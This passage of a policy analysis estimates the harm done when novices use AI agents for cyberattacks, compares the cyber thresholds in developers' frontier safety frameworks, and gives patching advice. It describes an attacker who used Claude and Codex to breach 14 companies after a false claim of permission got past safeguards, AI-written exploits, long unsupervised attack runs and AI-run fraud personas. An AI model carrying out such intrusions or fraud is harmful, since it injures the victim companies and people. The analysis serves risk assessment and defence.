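| Novices with AI | 2,000 | 10 | 2% | $50,000 | 400 | $20 million |
| Experts without AI | 50 | 20 | 20% | $500,000 | 200 | $100 million |
| Experts with AI | 50 | 60 | 20% | $500,000 | 600 | $300 million |

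The total loss caused by novices grows eightfold and the loss caused by experts only threefold, but experts still add far more damage in dollars. The two groups are close in the number of victims they add, 350 for novices and 400 for experts. A developer that cares most about the largest losses will therefore concentrate on experts, while one that cares about how many companies are breached has to take novices just as seriously.

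From the June breach, we know only that A × P was at least 14 for one attacker. Nobody has published A or P separately, and N and D are also unknown. D, the victims' loss, can be large even if the attacker earned nothing, because companies still have to investigate, rebuild their systems and tell their customers. Even so, analysts who had set P close to zero for people who can't write exploits should now raise it, at least for attacks on badly maintained systems.

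Multiplying the factors can also exaggerate the harm. If 2,000 novices search for the same flaw, they will find many of the same servers, and the tenth person to copy a database adds less harm than the first.

### What an attack costs

The campaign against more than 1,200 websites, which used the open-source program Cairn, shows that attempts can be cheap. The figures in Claims Journal work out to about $4 in AI usage per attempt and $50 per success, as about 8 per cent of attempts succeeded.

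Suppose instead that a person spent ten hours on each site and valued their time at $20 an hour. Each attempt would cost $200 and, at the same success rate, each success would cost $2,400. Attacking a small shop whose data would bring in $500 would lose money at that cost but make money at $50. Two smaller businesses were among those that told Reuters the attacker had got in.

The $50 in AI usage per breach leaves out servers, the work of setting up the agents and the risk of prison. It also leaves out the time it takes to turn stolen data into money, which an agent may not reduce much. If only one breach in 20 brings in anything, it has to earn more than $1,000 to cover the AI usage for all 20. An attacker who can't sell the data, as seems to have been the case in June, loses money even at $4 an attempt.

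Large companies are still attractive targets. Shao describes a Russian-speaking attacker who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. But low costs mean attackers no longer have to choose between a few rich victims and many poor ones, and this has also changed fraud. In April, a China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

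Stolen access makes an attack cheaper still. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes an activist who attacked many victims with stolen API keys. Such an attacker pays nothing for AI usage, so almost any target with something to steal is worth an attempt. The remaining limits are the attacker's own time, the supply of vulnerable companies and how long the stolen login keeps working. Estimates of A based on the price of a subscription will be too low for attackers with stolen access.

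### What the current thresholds cover

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires strong safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

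At the High level, OpenAI is partly concerned that automation would increase the volume of existing attacks, so the threshold could cover many moderate harms. But the framework as a whole addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At an average loss of $100,000, it would take a million breaches to reach even $100 billion.

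In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but the new document sets a lower threshold for severe harm: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Even if all the breaches in the June case counted as one incident, the 14 companies would have had to lose an average of $71 million each to reach the financial threshold.

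The same document sorts cyber abilities into three tiers. Tier 2 resembles High and tier 3 resembles Critical. Tier 1 covers help that is no better than public resources, but also "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies", with campaigns against multiple organisations among the examples. The second description fits what Claude did in the June case fairly well. The lowest tier therefore includes both a model that repeats a public web page and an agent that breaks into one company after another.

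Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Many small losses can add up to a large expected harm, but the words "high impact" seem to exclude routine break-ins at small firms. The April 2026 version added a lower type of threshold, the tracked capability level, for significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for a model's ability to escape oversight. It has not set one for cyberattacks, though it may add more.

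The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves lesser misuse to its usage policy. However, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyberattacks among four catastrophic risks that the law should address, and Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California's law sorts models into tiers for cyber offence.

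| Developer | Lowest cyber threshold that triggers extra safeguards | Does it cover novices who cause many moderate harms? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Partly, through the volume of attacks, but it doesn't mention novices |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1: adds expected harm at severe scale through high-impact attacks | Probably not |
| Anthropic | None in its voluntary policy | No |

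OpenAI and Anthropic do each have a threshold for biological and chemical weapons that a model reaches by giving enough help to novices with only a basic technical background.

### How the developers had classified these models

When OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December 2025, it already expected to reach that threshold soon. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI was therefore planning as though each new model could reach High.

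The next Codex model was the first that OpenAI treated as High, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. So the June attacker's Codex sessions ran on the last Codex model before the stricter safeguards. This probably made little difference to the breaches, since the attacker mostly used Claude to break in.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards it had introduced because of chemical and biological weapons. Its successor is also an ASL-3 model, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The version of Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 to February 2026 (dates from Anthropic, 2026) had no cyber threshold, so the ASL-3 label doesn't indicate that Opus 4.5 crossed one. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary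 on the Opus 4.6 system card, objects that this left decisions about cyber risk to Anthropic's discretion just as its tests were becoming too easy to be useful.

Anthropic has kept the separation since then. The *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, automated research and misalignment in its tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and puts the cyber tests in their own section. So neither model in the June case had crossed a cyber threshold at release, Codex because it had tested below one and Claude because it didn't have one.

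### Are the thresholds too high?

If a model below a safety threshold helped someone breach 14 companies, the threshold may be wrong. The best argument for this is that cyber harm accumulates. If the average breach costs $100,000 (an invented figure), then 10,000 breaches cost $1 billion, and about 700 people as successful as the June attacker could cause them. None of those attacks would come near OpenAI's figure for a single incident. Ordinary online fraud already costs billions of dollars a year, so it is normal for computer crime to cause large losses in total without a catastrophe.

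The condition about "reasonably hardened targets" has a similar problem. It suits a test of whether a model could attack a bank, but novices can choose companies that left a flaw unpatched for six months. A model might be useless against a bank and still help thousands of people break into neglected firms.

Total losses would be good evidence for this argument if investigators could isolate attacks by AI-assisted novices and found that those attacks cost billions of dollars a year. Researchers could also replay the attacker's June instructions on practice systems, with and without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to High models. A lower threshold would have protected real companies if those safeguards stopped most of the break-ins, but it would achieve little if the attacker's false claim of permission still got past them.

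The argument for leaving the thresholds alone starts from their purpose. OpenAI explains that it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards deal with many lesser harms. Fourteen breaches without confirmed profit are a serious crime, but they involve far less harm than these policies describe. There is also a good reason to treat biology differently. One novice with a biological weapon might kill thousands of people, so D is enormous even for a single success, while one novice hacker usually does limited damage.

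A threshold that every competent coding model crosses would also no longer distinguish between models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It could hardly do the same for every model that can exploit a flaw from 2022, and blocking all such work would mostly burden defenders.

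This argument would be stronger if the same attacker, or people like them, could breach most of the 14 companies with public exploits and no AI. It would also be stronger if open-weight models worked as well as Claude for these attacks, because stricter rules for Claude would then prevent few of them. Google DeepMind considers the second point when it assesses a model that has reached a threshold, along with how often related misuse has happened and how serious it was.

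The second argument is right about the thresholds' purpose, so the June case doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged Codex or that Anthropic broke its policy. But if ordinary safeguards are supposed to handle everything below the threshold, the case tested those safeguards, and they did badly. Neither company's published threshold would require stronger protection in response to the combined harm of thousands of small attacks.

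A lower threshold for cyberattacks, like the tracked level that Google DeepMind already uses for weapons, would be a reasonable way to fill this gap. It could be based on the total expected loss from many attackers and require less demanding measures than a severe threshold does, such as reviewing an account after its user asks how to sell stolen data. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it already applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical threshold, so a tracked level would mainly clarify when it must strengthen them. It would not settle who checks whether a model has reached that level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

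### What forecasters expected of novices

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI lowers the barrier for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and activists. It expected that over the following two years unskilled attackers would gain most in phishing and other ways of tricking people, and would get little or no help in moving through a victim's network. The general warning was correct, but the June 2026 attacker seems to have gained most in the kind of work where the agency expected AI to help least. Coding agents, which hardly existed in early 2024, probably explain much of the difference.

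In its May 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the agency expected AI-enabled intrusion tools to spread to more attackers. It thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The June breach is compatible with this forecast, because a person was involved throughout and the known flaws were not advanced. But it shows that the person need not be very skilled when the targets are weak. The Cairn campaign, in which agents worked on a site for about 23 hours with hardly any supervision, is harder to reconcile with the forecast.

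The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international panel of experts published in February 2026, reached a similar position. It noted that criminals could buy ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires, and that nobody had reported an attack carried out entirely by AI. Both assessments got the direction right. Neither estimated how many novices would succeed, so the June case can't show whether they expected too few.

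Quantitative models are easier to check because they give specific numbers. Murray and colleagues asked experts how a given score on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, would change each factor in the formula. They then ran the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges to get a spread of possible losses. The weak point is inferring a real attacker's chance of success from a test score. A full count of the June attacker's attempts would give a real value of P for a low-skilled person with Opus 4.5, which researchers could compare with what the experts predicted from that model's scores.

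### How fast ordinary companies should patch

Normal patching would have been fast enough for most of the flaws named in the published accounts. The fixes for PwnKit, Dirty Pipe, CitrixBleed 2 and Livewire were more than six months old by the first dated break-in, so a company that installed updates every month would have fixed all four.

Slow patching is nevertheless becoming more dangerous, because easier attacks lead to more attempts. Suppose that a company with an unfixed flaw faces one serious attempt a month, each with an 8 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds within six months is 1 − (1 − 0.08)⁶, or 39 per cent. If the number of attempts triples, the chance rises to 78 per cent. Even at that higher rate, a company that fixes the flaw within a week faces a chance of about 6 per cent. The 8 per cent figure comes from the Cairn campaign and may be too low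 for a server with a well-known flaw, in which case delay would be even riskier.

Agents also shorten the time a company can safely wait before installing a fix. Companies could often wait until someone published working exploit code, but Help Net Security reports that Claude wrote such code itself in the June case, so a public description of a flaw may now be enough for an attacker. In 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre observed that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and it expected AI to reduce it further.

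Few small firms can install every update within days, and they don't need to. They should start with systems that anyone on the internet can reach, such as remote login equipment, firewalls and public websites, especially those with flaws that the US government lists as already exploited. A few days is a sensible target for these systems. Machines that an attacker can reach only from inside the network can usually wait for the monthly update, although PwnKit and Dirty Pipe show why they can't wait for years.

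Patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. After fixing a flaw like CitrixBleed 2, a company also has to end all active login sessions, because a stolen session token can keep working after the update. Patching also doesn't stop attackers from logging in with stolen or guessed passwords, as they did in the FortiGate and Aur0ra campaigns, so remote logins need a second proof of identity. If a company can't update an exposed system within days, it should take the login page off the public internet until the update is installed.
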